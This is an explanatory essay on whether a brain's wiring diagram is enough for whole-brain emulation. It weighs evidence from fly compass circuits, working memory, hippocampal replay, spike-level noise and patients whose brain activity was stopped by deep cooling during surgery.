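# Is a Wiring Diagram Enough? Firing Patterns, the Connectome and Whole-Brain Emulation

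## What does a connectome record, and what does it leave out?

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed technology that would copy a particular brain into a computer. A scan would capture the brain's structure in fine detail, and software based on the scan would reproduce its inner workings closely enough to behave as the original did. Nobody has done this for any animal. Most proposals start from a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, usually with a count of the connections between each pair. Complete connectomes exist for a small worm, *C. elegans*, and for the fruit fly. In mice and humans, the largest maps cover about a cubic millimetre of tissue, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025).

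A connectome is a static map made from dead tissue. The electrical activity of a living brain changes from one millisecond to the next, and some neuroscientists argue that this activity carries information that no wiring map contains. The usual reply is that activity comes from structure, so a good enough copy of the structure will produce the right activity once it runs. The two sides often argue about different claims, because "the brain's activity matters" can mean several things.

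### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a cell with long, branching arms and a voltage across its outer membrane. Signals from other neurons raise or lower that voltage. When it reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that runs down its output branch, the axon. The axon contacts other neurons at synapses, where the spike releases a neurotransmitter, a chemical that binds to receptor molecules on the receiving neuron and changes its voltage. Excitatory synapses make the receiving neuron more likely to fire, and inhibitory synapses make it less likely to fire. A firing pattern is which neurons fire and when.

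Neurons also differ in how readily they fire for a given input. This property, intrinsic excitability, depends largely on a cell's ion channels, the proteins that let charged atoms through the membrane.

*Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) describes the connectome as a matrix in which the entry A_ij is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* reports about 130,000 neurons and 50 million chemical synapses in one female fruit fly. The matrix for that fly therefore has almost 17 billion entries, at least 99.7 per cent of which are zero.

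In Szalavitz's *Q&A with Sebastian Seung*, Seung, a computational neuroscientist who did much to popularize the word "connectome", compares the connectome to the route map at the back of an airline magazine, but with 100 billion cities and 10,000 flights out of each. The comparison also extends to what a connectome leaves out, since a route map doesn't show how many passengers each plane can carry or which planes are in the air at a given moment.

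### What the microscope picks up

Making a connectome destroys the brain. Researchers fix the tissue with chemicals, stain it with heavy metals, cut it into slices some tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice in an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Correcting the first version of the fly map took 33 person-years, according to Mineault. The images capture shape very well, showing every branch, every chemical synapse and even the small sacs of neurotransmitter inside the synapses.

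Connectomes record little about chemistry. In *A connectome is not enough* (2021), Scheffer and Meinertzhagen identify at least fifteen areas in which the fly's brain will need more study after its connectome is finished. Standard electron microscopy does not identify the neurotransmitter at a synapse or the receptors on the other side, so the connection's sign (excitatory or inhibitory), strength and speed stay unknown. Their best example is T5, a cell that responds to movement in one direction. To do that, it must react differently to inputs at the base and at the tip of its receiving branch. But its main inputs all appear to use the same transmitter, acetylcholine, so the most likely explanation is that the receptors differ along the branch, which even a perfect list of T5's connections would not show.

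Even knowing the transmitter does not always show whether a synapse is excitatory or inhibitory. Some mammalian neurons release both excitatory and inhibitory transmitters (*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*). The starburst amacrine cells of the retina are one example.

Other signals bypass chemical synapses. Gap junctions are direct channels between touching cells, and they are hard to see in tissue prepared the usual way. Neuromodulators are chemicals, such as dopamine or the small proteins called neuropeptides, that change how neurons and synapses behave, often well beyond a single synapse. Scheffer and Meinertzhagen mention a fly neuropeptide, SIFamide, that only four neurons are thought to make, while its receptors occur all over the brain. A wiring diagram is nearly useless for working out where such a substance acts. For the worm, *The neuropeptidergic connectome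 of C. elegans* provides a separate draft map of this "wireless" signalling, based on anatomy, gene expression and tests of which peptide binds which receptor.

A connectome's omissions depend partly on the method used to make it. The fly wiring diagram came with software predictions of each neuron's transmitter, and newer techniques can label particular molecules in preserved tissue. The term "annotated structure" here means a connectome plus whatever else fixed tissue can show, such as synapse size, cell shape and the molecules present. Receptors remain in place after the animal dies, even if a given microscope can't detect them, but spikes stop at death, so better microscopy can't recover them from dead tissue.

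### Seung's streambed

Seung makes the strongest popular case for the wiring in a talk, *I am my connectome* (2010). His hypothesis is that memories, and perhaps personality and intellect, lie in the connections between neurons. He had the audience chant the title, but told them it was a hypothesis that nobody yet had the technology to test.

Seung compares neural activity to the constantly moving water of a stream, and the connectome to the bed that guides it. Over long periods, activity also reshapes the connectome, as water reshapes a streambed, by creating and removing synapses and changing their size. Experience could leave a lasting mark in this way. Because personal identity also changes slowly, Seung argues, the connectome looks like the better candidate for it. In a passage from his later book, reproduced by The Marginalian (2012), he allows for two notions of the self, one based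 on fast-changing activity and the other on the slow-changing connectome, and says he is writing about the second because others have neglected it.

He also proposed a test. A pianist's memory of a sonata may consist of a chain of groups of neurons, each setting off the next. If researchers could work out the order of the neurons in such a chain from a connectome alone, they could predict the firing pattern during recall and check the prediction against a recording.

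The argument from slowness is weaker than it looks because wiring is not the only thing in the brain that changes slowly. Receptors and ion channels can also keep lasting settings. Seung's version of the connectome already includes the size of synapses, so he is defending something closer to an annotated structure than a matrix of connection counts.

### How much detail an emulation needs

*Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Sandberg and Bostrom's report on a 2007 Oxford meeting of philosophers and neuroscientists, sets out eleven levels of detail for emulating a brain. The coarsest models have only functional modules or whole brain regions. Level 4 has individual spiking neurons with changeable synapses. Level 5 adds ion channels, ion concentrations and the voltages in different parts of each cell, and level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules. Finer levels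 go down through proteins and single molecules to quantum interactions. In an informal poll, participants favoured levels 4 to 6, and the consensus was that emulation at those levels would require a scan with a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres.

Whole-brain emulation depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that at some level between the atom and the whole brain, finer details stop affecting what happens on the larger scale. Computers have this property, which is why an engineer can emulate one by copying its logic and ignoring the currents in its chips. Turbulent fluids lack it, and Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation will not work if brains lack it too.

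These levels describe what a running model must contain, but a scan may not need to record all of it. A level 5 model needs a voltage for every stretch of membrane, for example, but its builder might set them all to ordinary resting values and let the simulation update them from there.

Randal Koene, who took part in the workshop, later criticized its white paper in a MIRI interview, *Randal A Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014). He said the paper dealt almost entirely with collecting structural data and did not address system identification, the problem of working out how an unknown system behaves. In his view, nobody can settle the right level of detail without solving that problem.

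Zanichelli and colleagues adopt the 2008 framework and sharpen its distinction between simulation and emulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs for the same inputs and starting conditions by any means, while an emulation does so by reproducing the same internal causes at some chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but it would most likely invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

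The web edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* also sets minimum requirements for an emulation. It must include nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate synapse-level connectome, distinguish cell types, treat each neuron as at least a "point neuron" (a unit with a voltage and a threshold but no shape), and run on the timescale of spikes. "Nearly all" means 95 per cent of neurons in the web edition and 90 per cent in the full report, so the threshold is a convention. Recordings of activity are not on the list, but they are still needed, because a model can meet every requirement and be a bad copy. Zanichelli and colleagues regard recordings as indispensable for both tuning and checking a model. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons, who helped define the minimum, also asks for some non-neuronal cells, hormones, and wiring that changes with activity.

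### A model with four parts

Sandberg and Bostrom define emulation formally in terms of a state that evolves under fixed rules and outside inputs. Separating the wiring from the other fixed quantities gives a form that is convenient for the whole dispute:

dx/dt = f(x; W, p, u)

The left side is the rate at which the brain's state is changing, and f is the rule that determines it from four things.

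- x is the state: the values that change from moment to moment, such as voltages, firing rates and transmitter levels.
- W is the wiring, meaning which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses. This is the part a connectome supplies.
- p stands for the parameters, the slower-changing properties that fix how the state evolves. Excitability is one, and so is the strength of a single synapse.
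- u is the input from the senses and the rest of the body.

The division between x and p depends partly on timescale, because learning changes synaptic strengths. Over a few seconds, we can usually treat p as fixed.

Consider a single population of neurons that excite one another. Let r be its firing rate, on a scale where 0 is silence and 1 is full activity, and let w be the strength of the excitation it feeds back to itself:

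dr/dt = −r + s(wr)

The term −r makes activity decay when nothing sustains it. The function s is 0 when its input is below a threshold and 1 otherwise.

With w = 1 and a threshold of 0.5, a silent population feeds back nothing, so the switch stays off and r remains at 0. A fully active population feeds back 1, which is above the threshold, so dr/dt = −1 + 1 = 0 and it remains active. If a small disturbance lowers r from 1 to 0.8, r climbs back, because dr/dt = +0.2. If one raises r from 0 to 0.3, r falls back to 0. A pattern that a network settles into and returns to after a disturbance is called an attractor, and this population has two with the same wiring.

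Which of them the population settles into depends on its history. Suppose we add an input u inside the switch, making it s(wr + u), and give the silent population a push of u = 0.6. The rate climbs, passing 0.5 after about 0.7 units of time. If the push ends after that point, the activity sustains itself. The population then holds a record of the push that is not in w or the threshold.

If the threshold rises to 1.2 and w stays the same, full activity feeds back only 1, so the switch turns off and r falls to 0 from any starting point. The same wiring now has one stable state instead of two. The active state exists only if w is at least as large as the threshold, so an anatomist who measured w exactly, which is more than a synapse count provides, could not tell from w alone whether this population can sustain activity.

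Real neurons are noisy and their responses are graded, so nothing in a brain is as clear-cut as this example. But it is enough to distinguish the claims people make about recording.

### What a recording might be for

The state claim is that an emulation must start from a record of the brain's activity at a particular moment. With the threshold at 0.5, this means finding out whether r was 0 or 1 at the time of the scan. Godwin (2015), in *Heads in the Cloud*, comes close to making this claim. He compares an electron micrograph to a single frame of a film and doubts that anyone could estimate the state of the network well enough to restart it properly. Sandberg and Bostrom disagree. They concede that a structural scan would lose whatever the brain was holding only as ongoing activity, and they expect amnesia for the time just before the scan. But they rate it "very unlikely" that an emulation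 needs the dynamical state, since people recover from comas and from cold-water drownings in which brain activity stopped for a while. That rating is an informal estimate, and if it is wrong, most of the scanning methods they consider will be inadequate.

The calibration claim is that modellers need recordings of activity to work out parameters such as the threshold. In the toy population, they could learn a lot about the threshold by stimulating it briefly and seeing whether the activity lasts after they stop. Schons argues that the main obstacle to emulation is now getting the data to set such parameters, more than computing power, and Zanichelli and colleagues warn that structural data alone leave many of them unconstrained.

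The calibration claim has a strong and a weak form, which differ in whose brain must be recorded. In the strong form, the recordings must come from the same brain that is to be emulated. This would rule out emulating anyone who died without being recorded, and no current method can record every neuron in a living brain, even a worm's. In the weak form, recordings from other brains are enough, as long as something visible in the dead brain shows which parameter values to use.

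One such clue might be cell type. In Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, Seung notes that neurons of one type generally behave alike electrically, presumably because they have similar arrangements of ion channels. He proposes a "parts list" of types, with a model for each. If that works, researchers could measure the threshold in other neurons of the same type instead of the original ones. Cell type will not be enough, however, if an individual's learning alters thresholds within a type. Zanichelli and colleagues in effect assume the weak form holds for large brains. They want to learn how structure predicts function in small animals, where both can feasibly be measured, and then apply the result to mammals.

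Almost nobody disputes the generation claim, that an emulation must produce the right activity. Seung takes neural activity to be the physical basis of thoughts and feelings. A copy of the low-threshold population that went quiet after every push would be a failed copy, however exact its wiring. But it is easy to confuse this with the state claim, that someone must first have recorded the activity. Godwin partly conflates the two when he remarks that a photograph of a Ferrari does not convey what happens when the driver hits the accelerator. That is a good reason to want the parameters that determine how the car responds, but not a reason to need its speed when the photograph was taken.

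### What "preserving a mind" might mean

How much these claims matter depends on what the emulation is meant to preserve. A modest aim is to keep long-term memory and character. This is roughly what Sandberg and Bostrom call an "individual brain emulation", whose activity resembles the original brain's more than any other brain's and which retains most of the original's memories and skills. An emulation could lose its memory of the last few minutes before the scan and still qualify.

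Another aim is to reproduce the person's behaviour. The extreme case in the 2008 report is a personalised Turing test, in which people who knew the original cannot tell whether they are dealing with the person or the copy. Relying on this test alone is a problem, because the diary model could do well as long as the questions stayed close to the diary.

Another question is whether the emulation would be conscious, with experiences of the kind the original would have had. Sandberg and Bostrom list consciousness as a separate criterion but decline to examine it, and Zanichelli and colleagues also leave it out. Personal identity is a further question, because an emulation might be conscious and remember everything but still be a new person who resembles the old one. Godwin thinks even a flawless procedure would probably produce such a copy, an independent agent, and that continuity of consciousness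 is also desirable. Some theories of identity hold that an interruption in activity matters in itself, so a person could accept that the wiring holds every memory and still refuse the scan.

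## What information do brains hold only in their ongoing activity?

The self-exciting population in the toy model had two stable states, and nothing in its wiring showed which one it was in. If real brains keep anything important in this way, a scan of dead tissue will miss it. In *The Organization of Behavior* (1949), the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that every new memory starts out like this. He thought that an experience sets off activity that travels round closed loops of neurons, and that this reverberation alone holds the memory until slower growth at the synapses makes it permanent.

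Hebb could not record such a loop, but neuroscientists have since recorded many patterns that carry information the wiring lacks. Some last half a minute and others a tenth of a second, and brains can recreate some much more easily than others.

### A compass made of firing

The clearest example is a ring of fewer than 50 neurons in the fruit fly. In *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration* (2015), Seelig and Jayaraman fixed a fly's head under a microscope and let the fly walk on a floating ball. A stripe of light moved around the fly as it turned. The neurons carried a protein that glows more brightly when calcium enters a cell, which happens when the cell fires. One sector of the ring was bright at a time, and this "bump" moved around the ring as the fly turned. It kept following the fly's turns in complete darkness, though errors built up. The bump's position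 is therefore a running total of the fly's turns, corrected by landmarks when the fly can see them.

When a fly stood still in the dark, with no visual or movement cues, the ring still held the fly's heading, sometimes for more than 30 seconds. In some cases the glow grew faint, then came back in the right sector once the fly moved again. Firing too weak for the sensor to detect, or some other short-lived trace, may have preserved the heading in the meantime.

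Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, tested whether the firing itself stores the position. They gave these neurons a light-sensitive channel and aimed a laser at a sector away from the bump. A new bump grew there and the old one faded. After they turned the laser off, the new bump settled at a normal brightness, then either stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly round the ring. Changing which neurons were firing had changed the stored heading. Flies also use this heading to steer. In *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila* (2025), researchers made the bump jump by stimulating connected cells, and the fly typically turned soon afterwards to compensate. In 40 per cent of trials, the turn brought the bump back to where it had been.

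Kim and colleagues explain the persistence with a ring attractor. Each neuron excites its near neighbours and inhibits the rest, so a single bump of activity can sustain itself anywhere on the ring. *From the fly connectome to exact ring attractor dynamics* (Biswas, Stanoev and colleagues, 2024) derives models of this kind from the fly's connectome, but the wiring is the same whichever way the fly is facing. Seelig and Jayaraman found that the sector of the ring representing a given direction differed from fly to fly, and occasionally from one trial to the next in the same fly.

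### Holding something in mind

In mammals, the best-studied case is working memory, which keeps information available for a few seconds while an animal uses it. In the 1970s Joaquin Fuster and Garrett Alexander found neurons in the monkey's prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, that kept firing through the delay in a memory task. In a common version of the task, a spot flashes at one of several places on a screen, and the monkey keeps its eyes still for a few seconds before looking to where the spot was. Some neurons fire through the wait only if the spot was in a particular place, and *Exact neural mass model for synaptic-based working memory* cites evidence that this firing continues despite distractions.

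The obvious reading is that the firing is the memory. But single neurons rarely fire through the whole delay, and averaging over many trials can make scattered bursts look like a steady signal. Mongillo, Barak and Tsodyks offered an alternative in *Synaptic Theory of Working Memory* (2008). Spikes leave extra calcium in the sending side of a synapse, and for a second or so that calcium makes the next spike release more transmitter. The item could therefore stay in the synapses while the neurons are nearly quiet. Between spikes, the main equation is:

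du/dt = (U − u)/τ

Here u is the fraction of the available transmitter that one spike releases, and U is its resting value. Each spike raises u, which then falls back towards U at a rate set by τ. Mongillo and colleagues used U = 0.2 and τ = 1.5 seconds. If a burst of firing takes u to 0.9, it drops to about 0.56 after one second of silence and 0.3 after three, and after ten it is almost back to 0.2. While u is still high, a weak input to the entire network makes only the neurons that hold the item fire, and their spikes raise u again. In *Simulations of working memory spiking networks driven by short-term plasticity*, Tiddia, Golosio and colleagues (2022) built a network of spiking neurons that works this way, with occasional firing to refresh the synapses.

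Several experiments fit the synaptic account. Watanabe and Funahashi gave monkeys an attention task in the middle of the delay. The firing that had marked the remembered place disappeared during the attention task and came back afterwards. *History bias and its perturbation of the stimulus representation* (2026) reports that a trace of the previous trial's stimulus in macaque prefrontal firing similarly fell to chance after a new stimulus appeared, then returned towards the end of that stimulus's presentation, though another brain area could have held it in the meantime. *Intermittent rate coding and cue-specific ensembles support working memory* (2024) reports that groups of prefrontal neurons switch between "on" states, in which their firing shows what the monkey is remembering, and "off" states, in which it doesn't.

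To tell whether the firing has gaps, researchers need to record many neurons at once and examine single trials. In *Asynchronous firing and off states in working memory maintenance*, Mozumder, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded an average of about 177 neurons per session in two macaques. They divided the delay into 60 slices of 50 milliseconds. In one example trial, the combined firing of the recorded neurons was above its baseline in 57 of those slices, although hardly any single neuron seemed to fire persistently. This happened only when the spot was at the location that the recorded patch of cortex responded to most strongly. When the spot was elsewhere, the combined firing was above baseline in just one slice, so a researcher who had tested only that location would have concluded that there was no persistent firing.

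Mozumder and colleagues also looked for moments when all the neurons that preferred the same place fell silent together. They compared the longest gaps in the neurons' combined firing with those in shuffled data, which mixed spikes from different trials. Shared silences would have made the real gaps longer than the neurons' firing rates predict, but the researchers found no sign of this. If anything, the real firing was more regular than the shuffled version, as if the neurons took turns to cover the delay.

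Mozumder and colleagues also found off states when they measured information instead of raw firing. During an off state, the neurons' preference for one location over another shrank by about 78 per cent. Off states in prefrontal cortex weakly matched those in parietal cortex, further back in the brain, and were associated with a higher chance of error. The researchers conclude that firing carries the memory for most of the delay and that short-term synaptic changes may help maintain it during off states, though less reliably. They tested only memory for locations. The monkey recordings favour a combination of firing and synaptic change over either alone, though *Sustained alpha oscillations serve attentional prioritization in working memory, not maintenance* (2026) still presents the two accounts as rivals.

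Firing can also persist for reasons that have little to do with loops. Saber Marouf, Reboreda and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic cellular persistent firing sustains hippocampal spatial representations during working memory*, reduced the amount of one ion channel, TRPC4, in the mouse hippocampus, a region needed for memory of places and events. In brain slices, neurons with less TRPC4 mostly lost the ability to keep firing by themselves after a brief trigger. In live mice, persistent firing during a 30-second delay dropped sharply, and the animals chose the correct arm of a maze about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for controls. Unexpectedly, the firing reflected the mouse's current location rather than the arm it had to remember. In the four-part model, the firing belongs to the state x, but its ability to last depends on a parameter in p that a connectome doesn't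 show.

Whether spikes or synapses hold the information matters less for emulation than it might seem. Spikes and leftover calcium are both part of the brain's state, and a wiring diagram records neither. If firing suddenly stopped, the calcium would remain for a few seconds.

### Rhythms and replay

Some firing patterns carry information in their timing. While a rat runs, its hippocampus produces the theta rhythm, a wave of activity repeating roughly eight times a second. The hippocampus also contains place cells, each of which fires when the rat is in one part of its surroundings. O'Keefe and Recce (1993), in *Phase relationship between hippocampal place units and the EEG theta rhythm*, recorded both as rats ran along a track. As a rat crossed the area where a cell fired, the cell fired earlier in each successive theta cycle. The point in the cycle at which it fired therefore showed how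 far across the area the rat had got, as well as the firing itself showing that the rat was there.

As a result, cells that represent places behind, around and ahead of the rat fire in order within a single cycle of about 125 milliseconds. This compresses a route that takes seconds to run into a time short enough for synapses to register the order.

Place cells also fire when the rat is no longer running. Wilson and McNaughton (1994), in *Reactivation of hippocampal ensemble memories during sleep*, found that pairs of cells that had been active together on a track tended to be active together again when the rat slept afterward. Later recordings showed whole sequences repeating in their original order, many times faster. This replay seems to help stabilize memories. Girardeau and colleagues (2009), in *Selective suppression of hippocampal ripples impairs spatial memory*, used electrical pulses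 to interrupt the brief bursts of activity in which most replay occurs. These rats learned a maze more slowly than controls that received the same pulses at other times.

A good copy of a rat's brain must be able to produce theta and replay, but neither gives much reason to record the brain's activity at the exact moment of the scan, provided the copy has the circuits that produce rhythms. Theta stops and restarts many times a day, and its phase at any instant carries some information about the rat's position in the last tenth of a second. Replay resumes after long gaps, so something in the hippocampus must preserve the order in which the cells fire, most likely the synapses that changed during the run. Researchers understand rhythm-producing circuits best in crustaceans.

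### Patterns that do their work in passing

Other patterns carry information mainly while they are changing, rather than after they settle into an attractor. Mazor and Laurent (2005), in *Transient dynamics versus fixed points in odor representations*, recorded neurons in the locust's antennal lobe, the first stage of smell processing in an insect's brain. They represented the neurons' firing rates together as a single point in a space with one axis per neuron. When an odour arrived, the point moved along a path for a second or two. If the odour stayed, the point came to rest, and when the odour stopped, it returned by another route. The paths for different odours were easiest to tell apart while the point was moving. The neurons that receive signals from the antennal lobe also responded mostly during those periods and were almost silent once the point had come to rest.

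In motor cortex, one temporary pattern of activity sets up the next. Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2012), in *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, recorded from monkeys that had to wait for a signal before reaching for a target. The activity during the wait differed between reaches and was the starting point for the much larger pattern during the movement. In the four-part model, W and p stay fixed, and changing the initial x makes the same circuit produce a different reach.

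The plan for a reach is probably the purest example of information held only in activity, since the brain's structure can be identical before a reach to the left and a reach to the right. It is also the easiest to give up, because someone scanned while reaching for a cup would lose only that reach.

### How experience gets into the structure

Most memories outlast the activity that started them because the activity changes synapses. Many excitatory synapses have NMDA receptors, which let calcium into the receiving neuron only if transmitter has just arrived and the neuron's voltage is already raised. The calcium switches on enzymes, which within minutes add more of the receptors that carry the synapse's ordinary current, and the synapse grows. The change tends to fade over a few hours unless the cell makes new proteins to stabilize it.

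In the 1960s Bernard Agranoff and colleagues trained goldfish to avoid a shock and then gave them puromycin, a drug that blocks protein production. Fish that got the drug straight after training had lost much of the habit a few days later, while fish that got it an hour after training kept the habit. So for about an hour after training, the lasting memory depended on a process that the drug could still stop.

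Synapses also seem to average their activity over a long time before they settle on a size. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, looked in rat hippocampus for places where one axon made two synapses on the same branch of the same neuron. Both synapses in such a pair have had the same history, so any difference between them shows how imprecise the process is. Across 17 pairs the typical variation was only 8.3 per cent. That is remarkable, because a single spike often fails to release any transmitter. If it succeeds with probability p, the number of spikes needed to average out the randomness to a relative variation c is:

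n = (1 − p)/(p c²)

With p = 0.1 and c = 0.083, n is about 1,300 spikes, which take almost 22 minutes at one spike a second or 52 seconds at 25 spikes a second. A more reliable synapse needs less time. Bartol and colleagues treat these as minimum times because the formula covers only one source of randomness.

What a scan would capture depends on how recent the experience was. An experience from five seconds ago may exist only as firing and leftover calcium. One from twenty minutes ago is held partly in the size of synapses and partly in enzymes and other proteins that are still active, some of which a chemical scan might detect. By the next day, much of it should be in the synapses, though replay may go on reorganizing it for weeks. This fits the short amnesia that Sandberg and Bostrom expect, though it could cover a few hours if the scan misses the chemistry. Even a perfect recording of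 every spike at the moment of the scan would not recover most of what was lost from those hours, because most of it was not stored in firing.

### Eleven gigabytes and 59 terabytes

If each of the human brain's 86 billion neurons is either firing or not at a given instant, recording which ones are firing takes 86 billion bits, or about 11 gigabytes. For synapses, Bartol and colleagues estimate that the sizes they measured, which vary 60-fold, could represent at least 26 distinguishable strengths. At 4.7 bits per synapse, 10¹⁴ synapses could hold about 59 terabytes, more than 5,000 times as much. This figure is rough because it extrapolates from 17 pairs of rat synapses to an entire human brain. It also leaves out where each synapse goes, which *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity* counts as a further kind of storage.

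Information held in firing can be important even when it amounts to only a few bits, and a large store of information can be mostly noise. Seelig and Jayaraman divided the fly's ring into 16 sectors, so specifying the bump's position at that resolution takes four bits. Those four bits are the fly's entire sense of direction, though describing the ring's wiring takes far more.

The 11 gigabytes is also much too small for a full state, because it leaves out each neuron's voltage, the condition of its ion channels and the concentrations of calcium and neuromodulators. Mongillo's model alone has two changing values at every synapse, the release fraction u and the amount of transmitter still available. At one byte each, these would fill 200 terabytes, more than three times the estimate for synaptic strengths. Even the strengths aren't completely constant. *Energetics of stochastic BCM type synaptic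 plasticity and storing of accurate information* models how the number of receptors at a synapse fluctuates, and how much energy the cell must use to stop those fluctuations from erasing what the synapse stores.

### What one extra spike does

There is a good argument that an emulation doesn't need all of this, which no known instrument could capture in a snapshot. London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding in cortex*, recorded from the whisker area of the rat cortex. They found that one extra spike in one neuron leads to about 28 additional spikes in the neurons it contacts. From this they calculated that disturbances amplified by the network make each neuron's voltage fluctuate by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts, and that these fluctuations carry no information. They concluded that the cortex probably relies mainly on firing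 rates, because a code based on exact spike times would need large, sudden voltage jumps to stand out from the fluctuations, and they saw very few.

A simulation can go further by running the same brain tissue twice. In *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019) saved the complete state of a detailed model of 31,346 rat cortex neurons and restarted it twice, changing only the random events, such as whether a given synapse released transmitter. Within 20 milliseconds, the voltages in the two runs were more than half as far apart as those in unrelated runs. After about 400 milliseconds, the shared starting point no longer made a detectable difference. When they removed the randomness and added a single spike, the runs still diverged, but more slowly. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* (2024) describes a similar test with 3.5 million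 simulated neurons, where one added spike affected every area of the model in under 50 milliseconds.

Stray spikes and synaptic failures happen all the time in a healthy brain. If one of them changes the exact firing pattern within a fraction of a second, and the person's memories and character stay the same, then they can't depend on the exact pattern. Even if a copy started from a perfect recording, its firing would diverge from the original's in less than a second, just as the original's firing would have changed if one synapse had behaved differently.

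The argument holds, but only for the exact pattern. A coarser pattern can survive while its details change, just as the toy population recovered from small disturbances. Mozumder's monkeys held a location in memory with neurons that fired irregularly. *Between Perfectly Critical and Fully Irregular* also separates the coarse pattern from its details, in a model where each spike triggers m others on average. If m is below 1, the average effect of an added spike on the overall rate dies away, even though the effect in any single trial is unpredictable. So sensitivity to single spikes doesn't rule out a lasting memory in a self-sustaining pattern, but it does mean that many neurons would have to share the memory.

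Not all precise timing is noise. In *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) closely tracked mice's whisker movements and found that more than 70 per cent of spikes in that layer came in brief windows after a touch. The responses often varied as little as is theoretically possible. Nolte and colleagues saw some neurons fire with near-perfect reliability when the model received realistic whisker input. In both cases the precision came from the input u, so a copy with the right structure should reproduce it at the next touch.

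Single neurons can also affect behaviour. *A network model of the barrel cortex combined with a differentiator detector* cites experiments in which stimulating one neuron in motor cortex moved a whisker, and others in which rats responded weakly when one neuron in the whisker area was stimulated. However, the latter experiments used a rapid train of spikes, and a brief response doesn't show that one neuron can affect a lasting trait.

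### Which patterns would someone have to record?

An emulated fly needs a heading bump to steer, but the bump doesn't have to be where it was when the original fly died. In Seelig and Jayaraman's experiments, the ring settled into a single bump even in flies that had seen no landmarks while on the ball, and the bump then followed a landmark once one was visible. If the original fly had been walking straight in the dark, the emulation would lose that course but still have a working compass.

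The builder of an emulation needs to record a pattern of activity only if it holds something worth keeping that neither the brain's structure nor sensory input can restore. Examples include a phone number that someone is repeating under their breath and an experience too recent to have changed any synapses. The builder doesn't need to record theta rhythms or the replay of a route already stored in the synapses.

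The state claim would be much more serious if some lasting trait depended on a group of neurons that switched on years ago and never switched off. The patterns described here last about half a minute at most, but those experiments didn't test for anything longer. Watching an active brain wouldn't easily reveal such a group, because activity that has never stopped can look just like activity that the brain's structure would restart on its own. Telling them apart requires the activity to stop, so that researchers can see whether it restarts.

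## Do memory and character survive when the brain falls silent?

Surgeons who repair the aorta, the large artery that leaves the heart, sometimes cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity disappears, stop the blood flow, and then rewarm the patient. The cooling protects the brain, but the procedure is also the nearest thing to a direct test of the state claim in people. If a lasting memory or trait depended on a group of neurons firing without interruption, the patient should wake up without it.

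### Switching a brain off with cold

Doctors call the technique deep hypothermic circulatory arrest. At body temperature, the brain suffers damage after a few minutes without blood. Cold neurons use much less oxygen, which gives the surgeon time to work on an empty artery. The team connects the anaesthetized patient to a heart-lung machine that cools the blood. According to OpenAnesthesia's *Cerebral ischemia* (2015), the target is 15 to 22 °C, and the machine then pumps for another 20 to 30 minutes because nobody can measure the brain's temperature. The team stops the pump only once the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of voltages from electrodes on the scalp, is flat. The surgeon then has at most 45 to 60 minutes. Afterwards the machine circulates cold blood for a few minutes to wash out waste products and then warms the blood.

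The EEG fades in stages as a patient is cooled, and the first part of *Deep hypothermic circulatory arrest* (2001) gives the average temperature of each stage for 109 patients. Near 30 °C, isolated waves begin to repeat at intervals. Near 24 °C, bursts of activity alternate with flat stretches, a pattern called burst suppression. Near 18 °C, the trace goes flat, which is called electrocerebral silence. Patients varied so much that only 60 per cent had reached silence by 18 °C or after 30 minutes of cooling. Silence was certain only below 12.5 °C or after more than 50 minutes. The cortex also stops responding to signals from the body. An electrical pulse at the wrist normally produces a response in the cortex about 20 milliseconds later, and that response vanished at 21.4 °C on average.

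Rewarming does not run the same stages backwards. In the second part of the study, Stecker, Cheung and colleagues (2001) found that the response to the wrist pulse came back before any bursts did, and that continuous activity came last. A table in Hughes, Browndyke and Mathew's *Cerebral protection* puts the return of bursts at about 19 minutes into rewarming and continuous activity at about 47 minutes. The risk of neurological impairment after surgery was 1.56 times as high for each degree warmer the brain was when its EEG became continuous.

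So the brain spends most of an hour rebuilding its activity, and nobody supplies it with a record of what it was doing before.

### What the patients keep

It is easier to find out whether patients wake up than whether their memory and character have survived. *Deep hypothermia with circulatory arrest* (1993) covers 656 aortic operations with a median arrest of 31 minutes. Forty-four patients (7 per cent) had strokes and 66 (10 per cent) died early. The stroke rate rose with the length of the arrest, from 4 per cent below 30 minutes to 14.6 per cent at an hour or more.

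That series counted strokes and deaths, not memories, but the effect of time is still informative. If a memory existed only as firing, it would be lost as soon as the firing stopped, so a ten-minute arrest would destroy it as completely as an hour-long one. Damage that increases with the length of the arrest looks more like the result of too little oxygen.

Percy and his coauthors asked about character and memory more directly. For *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest in Patients With High Cognitive Needs* (2009), they sent questionnaires to 45 people with mentally demanding jobs who had been through the procedure, and 29 replied. The patients and someone close to them, usually a spouse, compared the patient before and after surgery on a scale where 3 meant "not much change". Patients averaged 3.01 and their relatives 3.00, almost the same as in a group who had aortic surgery without the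 arrest. A spouse is well placed to notice a change in personality, but the 16 people who did not reply may have included the worst affected, and a questionnaire filled in from memory will miss small losses.

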